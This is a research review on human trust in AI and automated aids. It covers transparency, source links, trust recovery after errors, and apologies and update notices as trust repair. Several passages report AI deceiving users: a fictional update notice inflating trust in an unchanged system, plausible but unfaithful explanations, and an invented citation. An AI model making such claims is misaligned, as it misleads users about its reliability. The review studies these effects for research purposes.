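Reasons are most useful when they let a user check the answer. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which users could do this. For each of 120 simulated missions, 193 people chose between two uncrewed vehicles. An aid scored the vehicles on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could discover them, then recommended one. Its recommendation was correct on 90% of missions for about half of the participants and on 65% for the rest.

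All participants saw the aid's final scores. Some also saw which hazards the aid had taken into account and how much each had changed a score. If a storm on the map added 14 minutes to a journey and the aid had added only 10, these participants could see the mistake directly. The others would have had to work it out from the total. Everyone had to accept or reject the aid's advice and say whether its information was accurate. They received feedback after every mission.

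People who saw the extra detail made faster and more accurate decisions and found the work less demanding. Without the detail, people with the 65% aid rejected more correct advice than people with the 90% aid did. The detail removed this difference because people could recognise the missions on which the weaker aid was right, instead of judging each recommendation by the aid's overall record.

The detail did not stop people from accepting wrong advice from the 90% reliable aid. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that people check a reliable aid less, which would make them less likely to benefit from seeing its calculations. That aid was wrong on only about 12 of the 120 missions, so participants had few chances to learn that checking was worth the effort.

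In their summary of the results, Gegoff and colleagues say that reliability raised trust and that transparency improved decisions, workload and usability. This fits the hope that trust depends on an aid's record and that transparency helps users with individual cases. However, even the less transparent version showed some of the aid's reasoning, so the experiment didn't test advice given without reasons.

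Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) compared transparent and opaque AI advice in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*. Eight sleep medicine professionals marked brief disruptions of sleep in overnight recordings. They did this without AI, with an AI system that gave no reasons, and with a transparent version that showed its confidence and which signals had most influenced it. They used the AI either from the start or only to check their finished work.

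When the professionals used the AI as a check, their scores for finding individual disruptions were a median of about 30% higher with the transparent version. Checking and reading the explanations took extra time, though, and most participants preferred having help from the start, which was faster. Seven of the eight were willing to adopt the system with minor or no changes.

Eight people are too few for a precise estimate. The scoring may also have favoured the AI, because the researchers had trained it on the same clinical standard used in these comparisons. People who simply agreed with the AI more often would therefore have tended to score better.

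### Why explanations often leave trust unchanged

On average, the link between explanations and trust is weak. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.2 between how explainable AI systems were and how much users trusted them. This correlation accounts for about 4% of the differences in trust.

Two experiments found the expected rise in trust. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), participants reviewed computer code with three versions of an AI assistant. Their average trust was 3.99 and 3.77 out of 5 for the two versions with fuller explanations and 3.41 for the version with little or no explanation. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), 128 people gave trust ratings about a quarter of a point higher when a language model explained charts of how an AI system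 had reached its output. Nearly all of this increase was associated with people feeling that they understood better.

If an explanation gave people a feeling of understanding but didn't help them find errors, it would raise their trust in good and bad answers alike. Neither experiment's trust ratings can rule this out.

In the fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues, explanations had no detectable effect on people's trust, on their confidence in their decisions or on how often they used the AI's verdict instead of doing more research. Each participant judged eight claims, and the AI was wrong about half of them. One group read the AI's reasons for its verdict, another read why it was more or less certain, and a third saw only the verdict and a certainty percentage. Everyone could open the two documents the AI had used.

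| | Reasons for verdict | Reasons for certainty | No reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the AI's verdict when it was right | 76% | 71% | 73% |
| Used the AI's verdict when it was wrong | 39% | 32% | 36% |
| Opened all the documents | 57% | 55% | 83% |
| Said they had used the documents in their decision | 71% | 65% | 68% |

All three groups could tell right verdicts from wrong ones fairly well, probably because they could read the evidence. Participants who saw no explanations opened more of the evidence, which may have made up for the missing explanations. Explanations therefore reduced reading somewhat without making decisions detectably better or worse. If the evidence had not been available, explanations might have had a much larger effect, good or bad.

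The nurse scheduling study found just as little change in people's decisions. The AI suggested six changes to a shift plan, such as giving someone a day off. Participants accepted an average of 4.44 suggestions without explanations and 4.50 with them, and their confidence barely differed (5.69 and 5.75 out of 7). The explanations were only a few words long, such as "reduction of overstaffing", so experienced planners may have learned little from them that they could not already see in the schedule.

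Eye tracking did show that participants spent a larger share of their time looking at the suggestions when these came with explanations (a median of 24%, compared with 19%) and a smaller share looking at the schedule (64%, compared with 71%). Rollwagen and colleagues think the explanations reduced the need to check the schedule. That would be an improvement if the explanations were a good substitute for checking, but the study didn't measure whether people accepted the right suggestions. With only 16 participants, it could also have missed a modest effect on acceptance.

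### Sources that users can open

An answer can refer to a source without letting anyone inspect it. Biswas and Lin give the example of an assistant that cites an agency's "official notice" for an application deadline but doesn't link to the notice. They measured how common such answers are using a data set of 489,283 pairs of chatbot answers and user replies from two collections of real conversations. They looked only at the pairs in which the user was replying to a checkable claim or recommendation.

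| Feature of the answer | Share of checkable answers |
|---|---|
| Refers to research, reports, experts or another authority | 31.9% |
| Contains a link or another source that users can inspect | 1.46% |
| Contains a written web address | 1.33% |

Answers that mentioned an authority were hardly more likely to include a web address than answers that did not. Mentions of an authority were still far more common than web addresses after allowing for mistakes in the automatic count. In a small check, about two-thirds of the answers that the software had counted as mentioning an authority actually did. Correcting for this would lower the share of answers mentioning an authority from 31.9% to about 21%, still 16 times the share with a web address.

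The collections include only what each platform's export preserved, and some exports may have dropped links that users saw on the screen. In the records from Perplexity, an AI search service, 40% of the answers with citation-like wording have no web address or other source attached.

Users questioned 29% of the checkable answers in their next message. They were more likely to ask for support, and more likely to dispute the answer, when it mentioned an authority, even after Biswas and Lin accounted for differences such as topic and model. Vague references to experts therefore don't seem to have stopped people from questioning answers.

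Users were 1.73 times as likely to ask for support, rather than carry on, after an answer with a web address as after one without, and 1.86 times as likely to dispute the answer. This doesn't show that links make people suspicious, because chatbots may give more links on disputed subjects or to users who have already shown doubt. The differences were much smaller for expressions of uncertainty, with ratios of 1.10 for asking and 1.04 for disputing.

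Doubt was also concentrated in certain conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five checkable answers, users questioned at least 71% of the answers. This group included 14% of the conversations that began with a request for technical help, compared with 5% of those about writing. Someone whose code fails to run has immediate evidence that the answer was wrong, which few people get when they ask for help with a letter.

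The records don't measure how much users privately trusted the chatbot. Biswas and Lin's method counts users as accepting an answer when they move on to another question, whether they believed the answer, looked it up elsewhere or decided to ignore it. If a user loses so much trust that they close the chat, their reaction to the last answer is missing from the data, because the analysis includes only answers that received a reply. Conversely, a careful user may ask "are you sure?" without trusting the chatbot any less.

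Asking the chatbot for its source is also a weak check, because the reply comes from the system that made the claim. Opening the source is better, but people seldom do so when it takes effort. Warren and colleagues cite earlier studies in which 10% to 28% of people clicked on the links AI systems provided. In their own experiment, the documents opened beside the answer, and 64% of participants read both documents for every claim. Three of the 208 opened none. Participants knew their task was to judge the verdicts, so they probably read more than they would in everyday use.

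Participants who trusted the AI less tended to use the source documents more (correlation of −0.29). One wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". Those who trusted it more tended to use its explanations more (correlation of 0.26). Heavy use of sources can thus indicate low trust, even though the sources can show a doubtful user that an answer is right.

Readable sources can mislead too. The researchers had removed the publishers' names, and some participants guessed how reliable a document was from its style. They tended to find documents with statistics more credible.

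### Opaque advice at work

Professionals can often ignore an AI tool's advice, whereas laboratory participants usually have to respond to it. In *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) observed radiologists in three departments of a large American hospital who used AI tools to help diagnose lung cancer and breast cancer and estimate the age of children's bones. The tools' results often differed from a radiologist's first judgement and came without explanations. This made radiologists in all three departments less certain about their diagnoses.

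Only the lung cancer radiologists regularly used the AI's results in their final judgements. They had developed ways of questioning a result by relating it to their own knowledge. This took considerable time, and they were already overworked. In the other two departments, radiologists usually either ignored the AI's results or accepted them without much thought.

The habits of ignoring the AI and accepting its results look like distrust and trust, but neither depends on whether a particular result is right. A radiologist who ignores every result will miss the tumours that only the AI detected, and one who accepts every result will repeat its mistakes. Opacity can therefore cause both under-reliance and over-reliance in the same department. It didn't have to cause either, since the lung specialists questioned their tools' results even though those tools also gave no reasons. Because this was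 a field study of working practices, it can't show how many diagnoses the questioning improved, or whether the other departments would have benefited from copying it.

Long experience can partly replace explanations. Balfe and colleagues studied British rail signallers whose automated system doesn't show which route it will set next. The signallers use their knowledge of how it usually behaves to decide when to step in, which may be why understanding mattered so much to their trust. This knowledge takes time to build and is useful only while the system keeps behaving the same way. A radiologist with a new AI tool doesn't have it yet, and an update could make some of it obsolete.

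### When a poor explanation lowers trust

Explanations can raise or lower trust in an AI, which suggests that secrecy is not the main cause of low trust. A 2024 review by Rosenbacke and colleagues, cited by Kraft and colleagues, found that clinicians' trust often rose when explanations were clear and relevant to their work, and could fall when explanations were ambiguous or too technical. In the fact-checking experiment, some participants found the reasons for the AI's certainty contradictory and confusing. Such differences in clarity may help explain why studies of explanations disagree so much, since "with explanation" can mean anything from a clear argument to a chart that few users can read.

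Users are sometimes right to trust an AI less after a bad explanation. One of Warren and colleagues' participants wrote, "Sometimes by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic." If the logic led to a wrong answer, the explanation was useful because it made the user doubt that answer. Losing trust is a mistake when the answer was right and only the explanation was muddled.

A good explanation makes a wrong answer more dangerous. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a thesis that includes the fact-checking experiment, distinguishes plausible explanations from faithful ones. A plausible explanation makes sense to a reader, while a faithful one reflects how the model reached its answer. A language model can write a plausible explanation that has little to do with its reasoning, and users may then feel sure of an answer for reasons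 that played no part in producing it.

Whether explanations improve decisions depends on how much more convincing they are for right answers than for wrong ones. Suppose an aid gives 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong, and a user accepts only the answers with convincing explanations. In both cases below, the explanations are convincing for 90% of the right answers.

| | Convincing for 30% of wrong answers | Convincing for 90% of wrong answers |
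|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 72 | 72 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 6 | 18 |
| Good decisions (right accepted or wrong rejected) | 86 | 74 |

Someone who accepted every answer without reading the explanations would make 80 good decisions out of 100. Explanations that are convincing mainly for right answers raise this to 86. When explanations are equally convincing for right and wrong answers, relying on them leads to worse decisions than ignoring them, because they contain no information about which answers are right. The user accepts 90 answers with these explanations but only 78 with the more useful ones, so the aid with the less useful explanations would seem to have earned more trust.

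This risk is particularly high with language models, which can produce fluent arguments for almost any answer, as Jones and colleagues' experiments showed. It is lower when users can check the explanation against other information, such as the storm on the map in Gegoff and colleagues' experiment or the documents in Warren and colleagues'. A developer could measure the risk before releasing an aid by asking people to rate its explanations without telling them which answers are right, then comparing the ratings for right and wrong answers.

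## How fast trust and use recover

When an aid makes a mistake and then gives a run of right answers, users' trust ratings, their reliance on its advice and the quality of their decisions can all return to their earlier levels, but not always at the same speed. Suppose a nurse rates her trust in an aid at 6 out of 7, follows 80% of its advice and gets 85% of her cases right. The aid then makes several mistakes in one week. A month later, she rates her trust at 4, follows 78% of its advice and still gets 85% of her cases right. A researcher who looked only at her trust ratings would see lasting damage, even though her reliance has almost recovered and her decisions are as accurate as before.

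The earlier level of trust is also not always the right target. If the aid never deserved a trust rating of 6, a user who returns to 6 is overtrusting it again. Trust may also be rising anyway, in which case a user can regain the earlier level and still trust the aid less than people who never saw an error.

Han and Ko (2025), in *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory*, gave 294 South Koreans three rounds of investment advice. Among people who received only good advice, average trust rose from 4.60 out of 7 in the first round to 4.88 in the third. Among those who received one bad recommendation in the second round, with no explanation afterwards, it rose from 4.55 to 4.73. The second group's trust had recovered to above its first-round level but was still slightly lower than that of the group that saw no error. The averages combine people who had AI advisers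 with those who had human ones, though the type of adviser had no detectable effect on how trust changed over the rounds.

### How many right answers make up for one error

The Beta model described earlier gives a simple answer. A failure adds *wf* to the evidence against the aid (*b*), so successes, each adding *ws* to the evidence in its favour (*a*), have to raise *a* in the same proportion. If trust was T before the error, the number of successes needed is:

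successes needed = T × wf ÷ ((1 − T) × ws)

| Trust before the error | Successes needed if errors and successes count equally | Successes needed if errors count three times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.80 | 4 | 12 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 27 |
| 0.95 | 19 | 57 |

The formula doesn't include the length of the aid's record. In the earlier example, an error lowered a new user's trust by 18 points and an experienced user's by only 2, but both started at 0.80, so both need 12 right answers to return to that level. Trust can therefore take a long time to recover fully from a small drop if it started high. With a = 95 and b = 5, one error lowers trust only from 0.95 to 0.92, yet the user needs 57 right answers to regain those 3 points. Few experiments could detect such a small gap, so a researcher would probably report that trust had recovered almost immediately.

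Most of the recovery comes early. The new user's trust falls from 0.80 to 0.62 after the error, then climbs to 0.71 after four right answers, 0.76 after eight and 0.80 after twelve.

If errors count three times as much as successes, an aid has to be right 12 times out of 13 (92%) to keep trust at 0.80.

The weights in this example are illustrative, and real recoveries may be quicker. In Yang and colleagues' memory experiment, about three right answers made up for one error. Strickland and colleagues' model, which keeps a slow and a fast estimate of the aid's accuracy, also predicts a faster recovery. With the learning rates given earlier, the fast estimate returns to about 0.80 after two right answers and the slow one after four. If they start from 0.95, the fast estimate needs 5 right answers to recover and the slow one needs 15. The two models' predictions differ most for highly trusted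 aids, and many experiments are too short to show which model is more accurate.

### Quick recoveries

In *The Trust Recovery Journey*, Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2024) had 208 people evaluate 14 legal cases before and after seeing an algorithm's advice. The algorithm made an error either early or late in the series. People's trust ratings fell significantly after both early and late errors but soon recovered. Their reliance on the advice fell significantly only after early errors, and it also recovered.

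Kahr and colleagues conclude that late errors reduce trust less than early ones and that trust recovers faster after them, perhaps because people who have seen an aid perform well become more tolerant of an error. This fits the Beta model, in which an error after a long record causes a smaller drop in trust, which becomes undetectable sooner.

Part of the recovery may also be ordinary growth in trust. In *It seems smart but it acts stupid* (2023), people estimated prison sentences for 20 criminal cases with advice from an AI system. When the system was accurate, their trust ratings rose over the series and their reliance did not decline.

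Trust can also return within minutes when users can see for themselves that the problem is over. Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, put 40 people in a driving simulator and let them watch YouTube videos while the car drove itself. On one drive of about 15 minutes, the car twice swerved strongly towards the neighbouring lane for around 20 seconds. Participants rated their trust eight times during the drive.

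Among the 20 people whose car failed early in the drive, trust fell immediately. It was rising again ten seconds after the second failure ended, and it recovered fully before the drive ended. Drivers watched the road more during the failure and soon went back to their videos. The result may not carry over to decision aids, because a self-driving car does more than give advice. A driver can also see that the car is staying in its lane again, while someone asking a chatbot about tax law can't see that its answers have improved.

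Ebinger and colleagues did not find that late failures damaged trust less than early ones. Trust fell by an average of 31% when the failure came early and 35% when it came late, a difference that chance could explain. With 20 people in each group, they could have missed a modest effect. However, they measured each fall right after the failure, which avoids the distortion from averaging ratings over a whole session.

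### Slow and incomplete recoveries

*Mitigative Strategies for Recovering from Large Language Model Trust Violations* (Martell, Baweja and Dreslin, 2025) found a much slower recovery. The researchers, at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, showed 68 people a language model's answers to 20 trivia questions and introduced an error on the third. For each answer, participants rated its reliability and their overall trust in the model.

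Trust dropped immediately after the error, then recovered far more slowly than participants' ratings of the answers' reliability. The recovery followed a logarithmic curve, with quick gains at first and smaller ones later. In their comments, participants still expressed distrust despite the model's later accuracy. Every participant received one of three measures meant to restore trust, so recovery might have been even slower without them.

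This lag may have been reasonable, because trust in the model should take account of its earlier error even when its current answer is right. The model had been right 67% of the time after three questions, and its record reached 95% only on the last question. Martell and colleagues warn that early errors may damage trust "irrevocably", but 17 more questions are too few to establish that. By the Beta formula, someone who started at 0.95 and counted an error three times as much as a right answer would still have needed 40 more right answers to return to 0.95 when the experiment ended.

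Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, studied a longer lapse. They had 131 people classify 216 images with advice from a simulated AI system. Some people sorted geometric shapes by hidden rules, while others judged whether pictures were real or AI-generated. The advice was right about 90% of the time for the first 72 images. Its accuracy fell to 75%, 60% and 45% over the next three sets of 24 images, before returning to 90% for the last 72.

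The researchers measured performance with d′, a score for how well people can tell two categories apart, where 0 means guessing. Average performance was about 2.0 before the lapse, between 1.3 and 1.4 during it and 2.0 afterwards. People's self-reported use of the advice also returned to its initial level, but their trust did not recover substantially over the last 72 images. Trust had fallen during the lapse, though not clearly until the advice was less than 75% accurate.

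Whether trust should have returned depends on how people interpreted the lapse. If all answers are counted equally, the AI's expected cumulative accuracy was 90% after the first 72 images, 75% after the lapse and 80% at the end. Someone who judged the AI by its whole record was therefore right to trust it less at the end than before the lapse, while someone who realised that the fault had passed should have gone back to expecting 90%. Peters and Scharlau did not ask people to estimate the AI's accuracy, so lasting distrust here could reflect either a sensible average or a failure to notice the improvement.

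### Trust that does not follow the aid's accuracy

Trust sometimes fails to rise even when an aid improves from useless to perfect. Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, asked 80 people to judge whether each of 300 images contained more orange or more blue. For one group, the aid's accuracy rose from 50% to 100%, increasing by 10 percentage points every 50 images. For the other, it fell from 100% to 50%. Participants learned the right answer after every image and rated their trust after every ten.

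Trust stayed roughly level in both groups. People who started with the perfect aid trusted it more throughout than the other group trusted theirs, although its accuracy had fallen to 50% by the end. Those who started with the 50% accurate aid did not trust it significantly more once it was always right. The same level of trust can't suit both 50% and 100% accuracy, so feedback alone did not produce calibrated trust.

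Holland and Neyedli suggest that feedback kept trust stable, because trust fell in both groups when Rittenberg and colleagues ran an earlier experiment without feedback. But *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024), an earlier study from Holland and Neyedli's own laboratory, also found no significant change in trust among another 80 people who did a similar task without learning the right answers.

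That experiment measured reliance as the share of disagreements in which people switched to the aid's answer. Reliance tended to rise as the aid improved and to fall as it got worse. Neither trend was statistically significant alone, but the difference between them was. People therefore seem to have adjusted their use of the aid a little without reporting any change in trust.

In both of these experiments, and in Peters and Scharlau's, people's accuracy rose and fell with the aid's. This is weaker evidence of changing reliance than it may appear. Suppose someone is right 65% of the time alone and switches to the aid's answer in half of all disagreements. In a task with two options, that person's final accuracy is the average of their own accuracy and the aid's:

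| Aid's accuracy | User's accuracy alone | Share of disagreements in which user switches | User's final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 65% | 50% | 57.5% |
| 100% | 65% | 50% | 82.5% |

The user's decisions improve by 25 percentage points because the advice is better, even though trust and reliance have not changed. An organisation that tracks only results could wrongly conclude that its staff have regained confidence in the aid.

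In the 2023 betting game, by contrast, decisions could not improve this way, because participants had to judge for themselves whether each answer was right. Dhuliawala and colleagues found that, late in the game, people who had seen five confident errors judged the answers almost as well as the control group but still bet less.

### Why the studies disagree

The experiments differ in so many ways that their recovery speeds are hard to compare.

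| Study | Errors, confidence scores and feedback | Length | Recovered | Recovered slowly or not at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kahr and colleagues | Occasional error, early or late | 14 cases | Trust ratings and reliance | |
| Han and Ko | One error, which feedback revealed | 3 rounds | Trust ratings | |
| Ebinger and colleagues | Two visible failures of about 20 seconds each | 15-minute drive | Trust ratings and attention to the road | |
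| Martell and colleagues | One error on the third question; confidence scores for some participants | 20 questions | Reliability ratings of single answers | Trust ratings |
| Dhuliawala and colleagues | Five errors in a row with high confidence scores; feedback every time | 60 questions | Judgement of the AI's answers | Size of bets |
| Peters and Scharlau | About 29 errors in 72 answers; no confidence scores; feedback only in practice | 216 images | Performance and self-reported use | Trust ratings |
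| Holland and Neyedli, improving aid | About half of the first 50 answers wrong, then steadily fewer; feedback every time | 300 images | Accuracy | Trust ratings |

The studies disagree partly because they used different measures. Martell and colleagues, Dhuliawala and colleagues, and Peters and Scharlau each found that one measure recovered faster than another among the same participants, so differences between samples or tasks can't explain those gaps. But Kahr and colleagues and Martell and colleagues reported very different recovery speeds even though both used trust ratings.

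More errors seem to do more lasting damage. In the betting game, three or more confident errors lowered bets until the end, while a single one had no significant effect. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, 90% of people were willing to let a robot try again after one failure, but only 63% after two. The number of errors can't fully explain how long the damage lasts, though, because Martell and colleagues found slow recovery after just one.

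Their error came on the third question, before the model had built up much of a record, and Kahr and colleagues' results suggest that this timing could matter. But Ebinger and colleagues found that timing made no difference, and in *When Algorithms Err* (2023) the timing of errors no longer had a significant effect on reliance when users had more control over how to use an algorithm's predictions.

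Stated confidence is another possible cause. The errors in the betting game came with high confidence scores, which may have made people doubt all later scores. To test this, researchers would need to show two groups the same errors, one with high scores and the other with low scores, and compare how quickly each group recovered. None of the experiments in the table made that comparison.

None of these studies randomly assigned people to receive or not receive feedback during recovery. Feedback should matter, since Jones and colleagues found that people without it followed good and bad advisers about equally often. People who can't tell good advice from bad will also have trouble noticing that an aid has improved. Jones and colleagues point out that decisive feedback never arrives on some historical, interpersonal and political questions.

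Users' knowledge may also affect how much trust falls and recovers. In Han and Ko's experiment, people with greater financial literacy lost more trust after the bad recommendation and regained more afterwards. A study of experts could therefore find both a larger drop and a stronger recovery than a study of novices using the same aid.

The experiments were also short. The betting game lasted an average of 6.7 minutes, so its "long-term" effect persisted over dozens of questions rather than weeks. Dhuliawala and colleagues suggest that longer gaps between uses might soften strong feelings of trust or mistrust. If so, someone who uses a chatbot once a week could regain trust after an error with fewer right answers than a laboratory participant would need, even though the recovery would take longer.

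### When users stop looking

Participants in most of these experiments kept seeing the aid's advice whether they trusted it or not. Outside the laboratory, people who lose trust in an aid can stop using it, and then they no longer see the correct answers that might restore their trust.

Suppose a user is right 70% of the time alone and consults an aid only when she expects it to do better. Her trust in it is 0.80, with a = 8 and b = 2. The aid makes one error, which she counts three times as much as a success, so her trust falls to 0.62 and she stops using it. Four right answers would raise her trust to 0.71, enough for her to use it again, but she doesn't see them because she no longer consults it. If the aid is right 90% of the time, she gets 20 fewer right answers in every 100 cases by working alone than she would by accepting its advice.

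Too much trust is easier to correct in this respect. Someone who relies on a poor aid keeps encountering its errors and may eventually notice them, whereas someone who avoids a good aid gets no new evidence about it. The user in the example could get such evidence by occasionally asking the aid about cases whose answers she will learn anyway, before deciding whether to depend on it again.

Laboratory results may overstate how often trust recovers in everyday use. Participants in Tolmeijer and colleagues' study could choose whether to see the AI's suggestion, and they looked at it less often as the bad advice continued.

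There is evidence from hospitals that people can ignore an aid for years. Many hospitals use software that warns doctors when a prescription may conflict with a patient's allergy. The review *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* describes a study by Topaz and colleagues in which doctors at two large academic medical centres overrode 83.3% of these alerts in 2004 and 87.6% in 2013. Bryant and colleagues found that 1,183 of 1,302 drug allergy alerts (91%) were overridden at two university hospitals.

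Doctors who override most alerts may be right to do so. If 95 of every 100 alerts are false, overriding 90 may be good practice, provided that the five real warnings are among the ten the doctor heeds. But *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) notes that repeated false alerts can make overriding a habit, so that clinicians miss warnings that could have prevented harm.

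Doctors may also ignore alerts for reasons other than distrust. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, distinguish two possible causes. Doctors may have too much complex work and too little time to pick out the useful alerts, or they may have become desensitised by seeing the same alert repeatedly. An overloaded doctor might use the alerts more as soon as the workload fell, without any change in trust, whereas a desensitised doctor would first have to start reading them again.

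The override figures come from software that kept producing many unhelpful alerts, so they show lasting disuse but not whether doctors would return to a better system. A hospital could test this by improving its allergy alerts and checking whether doctors became more likely to heed the real warnings. It might have to improve other alerts too, because the allergy review reports that fatigue from one type can make doctors less responsive to the rest.

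## Apologies, explanations and updates after an error

After an error, correct answers restore trust slowly, and they can't restore it in users who have stopped looking at them. Developers can try to speed this up with a message, such as an apology or a notice that they have updated the system. Researchers call this trust repair. With each kind of message, developers try to convince the user of something different.

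| Message | What the user has to believe | What the user could check |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | The aid, or someone behind it, regrets the error | Almost nothing |
| Denial | The aid was not at fault | Whether something else caused the error |
| Promise | The aid will do better | Later answers |
| Explanation | The error had a known cause | Whether errors occur mainly where that cause is present |
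| Model update | The system has changed | Test results from before and after the change |

In the Beta model, a user who accepts a denial does not count the error. If the user instead accepts a notice that the system has been updated, they have reason to discount its entire earlier record, including the successes, because a different system produced it. Regret alone should not change the count, since a person can be sorry about a mistake and still repeat it.

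### Four messages after the same errors

In 2024, Pareek and colleagues compared an apology, a denial, a promise and an update notice with no message. A simulated AI system named pictures, and 300 participants judged whether each name was right. Half of the participants saw shapes and half saw animals. Half of the pictures were familiar, such as circles or cats. The others showed obscure animals, such as a markhor, or shapes the researchers had invented and named, such as "Tenectus". Participants received no feedback. They correctly judged 99.7% of the names for familiar shapes and 90% for familiar animals, but about half of the names for unfamiliar pictures, no better than guessing.

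The AI was right on 80% of the first ten pictures, 20% of the next ten and 80% of the last ten. A familiar picture came before each unfamiliar one, so the researchers could see whether an obvious error made people doubt the next name, which they could not check. The odds that participants accepted the AI's name for an unfamiliar picture were about 1.6 times as high when it had just named a familiar picture correctly as when it had just got one wrong. Someone who accepts half of these names after an error would accept about 62% after a correct answer.

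It was sensible for participants to judge the AI by the answers they could check, because they had no other evidence. But Pareek and colleagues warn that this misleads people when an aid's accuracy differs between familiar and unfamiliar cases. For example, an aid that recognises every cat may often misidentify markhors because it was trained on very few pictures of them.

After the run of errors, average trust fell from 3.94 to 3.20 out of 7 for shapes and from 4.42 to 3.72 for animals. These falls were modest given that the AI's accuracy had dropped from 80% to 20%, though participants could recognise errors on only half of the pictures.

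Participants then saw one of the four messages or none, judged the last ten pictures and rated their trust again. The researchers had used ChatGPT to draft the messages, each of which acknowledged the loss of trust, made its particular point and ended with a hope that the participant would trust the AI again. After the update notice, participants waited six seconds, which made the fictional update more convincing. The table compares final trust in each message group with final trust in the group that saw no message, after adjustment for participants' earlier trust. The figures are calculated from the differences that Pareek and colleagues report between pairs of messages.

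| Message | Shapes (points on a 7-point scale) | Animals (points on a 7-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Model update | +0.71 | +0.72 |
| Apology | +0.32 | +0.26 |
| Promise | +0.04 | −0.03 |
| Denial | −0.24 | −0.34 |

The update notice raised trust above its level before the errors. Pareek and colleagues also call the apology effective, but the evidence is weaker. The apology did significantly better only than the denial, while the update notice also did significantly better than the promise and no message. With 30 people per message in each task, chance could explain why the apology did slightly better than no message and why the denial did worse.

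Participants' comments suggest why the update notice worked best. One wrote, "I assumed the updated model would produce more accurate judgements." Some found the apology moving, while others dismissed it because an AI has no feelings. The promise failed to persuade a participant who "assumed it was doing its best already". People who had seen the AI confuse common shapes or animals found the denial deceptive, and one asked, "Who is to blame if not it?!"

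The group that saw the update notice ended up trusting the AI more than its answers justified. The AI was no more accurate on the last ten pictures than on the first ten, so the extra trust must have come from the fictional claim that the system had improved.

### An apology alone

In two later experiments, published in *AI & Society* in 2026 and summarised in OwnYourAI's *Apologizing artificial intelligence*, a simple apology from an AI adviser did not significantly restore people's confidence in its advice or their reliance on it. Participants estimated weights in one task and rated attractiveness in the other, with advice from an AI system or a human expert. The adviser gave accurate estimates, made one large error, and then either said nothing or apologised, sometimes giving a cause.

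| Response to the error | What participants learned |
|---|---|
| No apology | Nothing |
| Simple apology | The adviser was sorry for the imperfect recommendation |
| Apology with an internal cause | The tool did not yet support certain features in the image |
| Apology with an external cause | The information fed into the AI had not included similar images |

When the adviser erred and apologised, the weight of advice (how far people moved from their own estimate towards the advice, as a share of the gap) fell by an average of 0.45 for the AI and 0.34 for the human. Suppose someone first estimates 60 kg, receives advice of 80 kg and would normally move halfway, to 70 kg. After these falls, that person would move only to 61 kg on the AI's advice and to about 63 kg on the human's. Although people reduced their reliance on the AI more, their reported confidence in its advice did not fall significantly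 more than their confidence in the human's.

Giving a cause improved reliance in the weight task but not in the attractiveness task. In the weight task, an external cause improved reliance more than an internal one, and it increased reliance on the AI more than on the human expert. The researchers suggest that people see an AI's competence as fixed and so expect an internal fault to persist. *Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues, 2025) cites a related finding by Kim and Song that machine-like agents regained more trust by blaming something external, while human-like agents regained more by blaming themselves.

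The two causes can be hard to tell apart. A tool that cannot handle a certain feature and a tool whose data lacked similar images have much the same problem, and either explanation could help a user guess where the next error will occur. The advantage of blaming an external cause might therefore depend on the wording.

Neither these experiments nor Pareek and colleagues' study shows a simple apology clearly outperforming silence, although the experiments seem to contradict the study's ranking, in which the apology came second. Pareek and colleagues' participants also saw ten more pictures, with the AI's accuracy restored, before they rated their trust again, so even the group that received no message had reason to recover some trust. Martell and colleagues found no difference between three repair strategies in their 2025 trivia experiment.

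### Preferred apologies and continued use

People may not prefer the apology that helps them judge an aid. Ashktorab and colleagues showed 162 people conversations in which a chatbot made a mistake with a fictional user called Alice. It suggested nursing or teaching when she said she liked solving problems, invented a citation, or gave a reservation time without allowing for time zones. Participants saw apologies in pairs and chose one from each pair. The apologies either said only "I'm sorry", explained the cause, or focused on the harm to Alice. A correct or more suitable answer followed every apology.

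People generally preferred the apology that explained the cause of the error and liked the bare apology least. About half of those who chose an explanation said they valued knowing what had gone wrong. Among those who rejected one, 12% thought it made excuses or shifted blame. For the biased career advice, however, people preferred the apology that acknowledged the harm. For the invented citation, no apology was significantly more popular than another.

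The explanation for the invented citation was that the chatbot generates answers from patterns in its training data without checking them. This explanation should lower a user's trust in every citation the chatbot gives. The cause of the wrong reservation time was much narrower. Participants seem to have recognised this difference, because they were more willing to trust the chatbot's next answer after the wrong time than after the invented citation. A good explanation can therefore give users reason to trust a chatbot less, even when they like the explanation.

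Ashktorab and colleagues measured preferences in imagined conversations, so their results cannot show which apology would change reliance. TU Dortmund reports a 2026 experiment that did measure use. In it, 261 people used conversational AI agents that failed and then tried to repair trust, either in a human-like way or by explaining the failure. Both approaches restored trust ratings to a similar degree, but more people kept using the agents that explained the failure. Whether continued use benefited people depends on how good the agents' later answers were.

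Admitting an error can also tell users something they didn't know. In *Evaluation of Failure Communication Strategies for Trust Repair in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), people built LEGO cars with instructions from a language-model assistant. They trusted it more when it told them about its mistakes than when it made no attempt to repair trust, and telling them early tended to work better. This may be because an early admission, unlike a general apology at the end, lets a builder replace a wrong brick before adding others on top.

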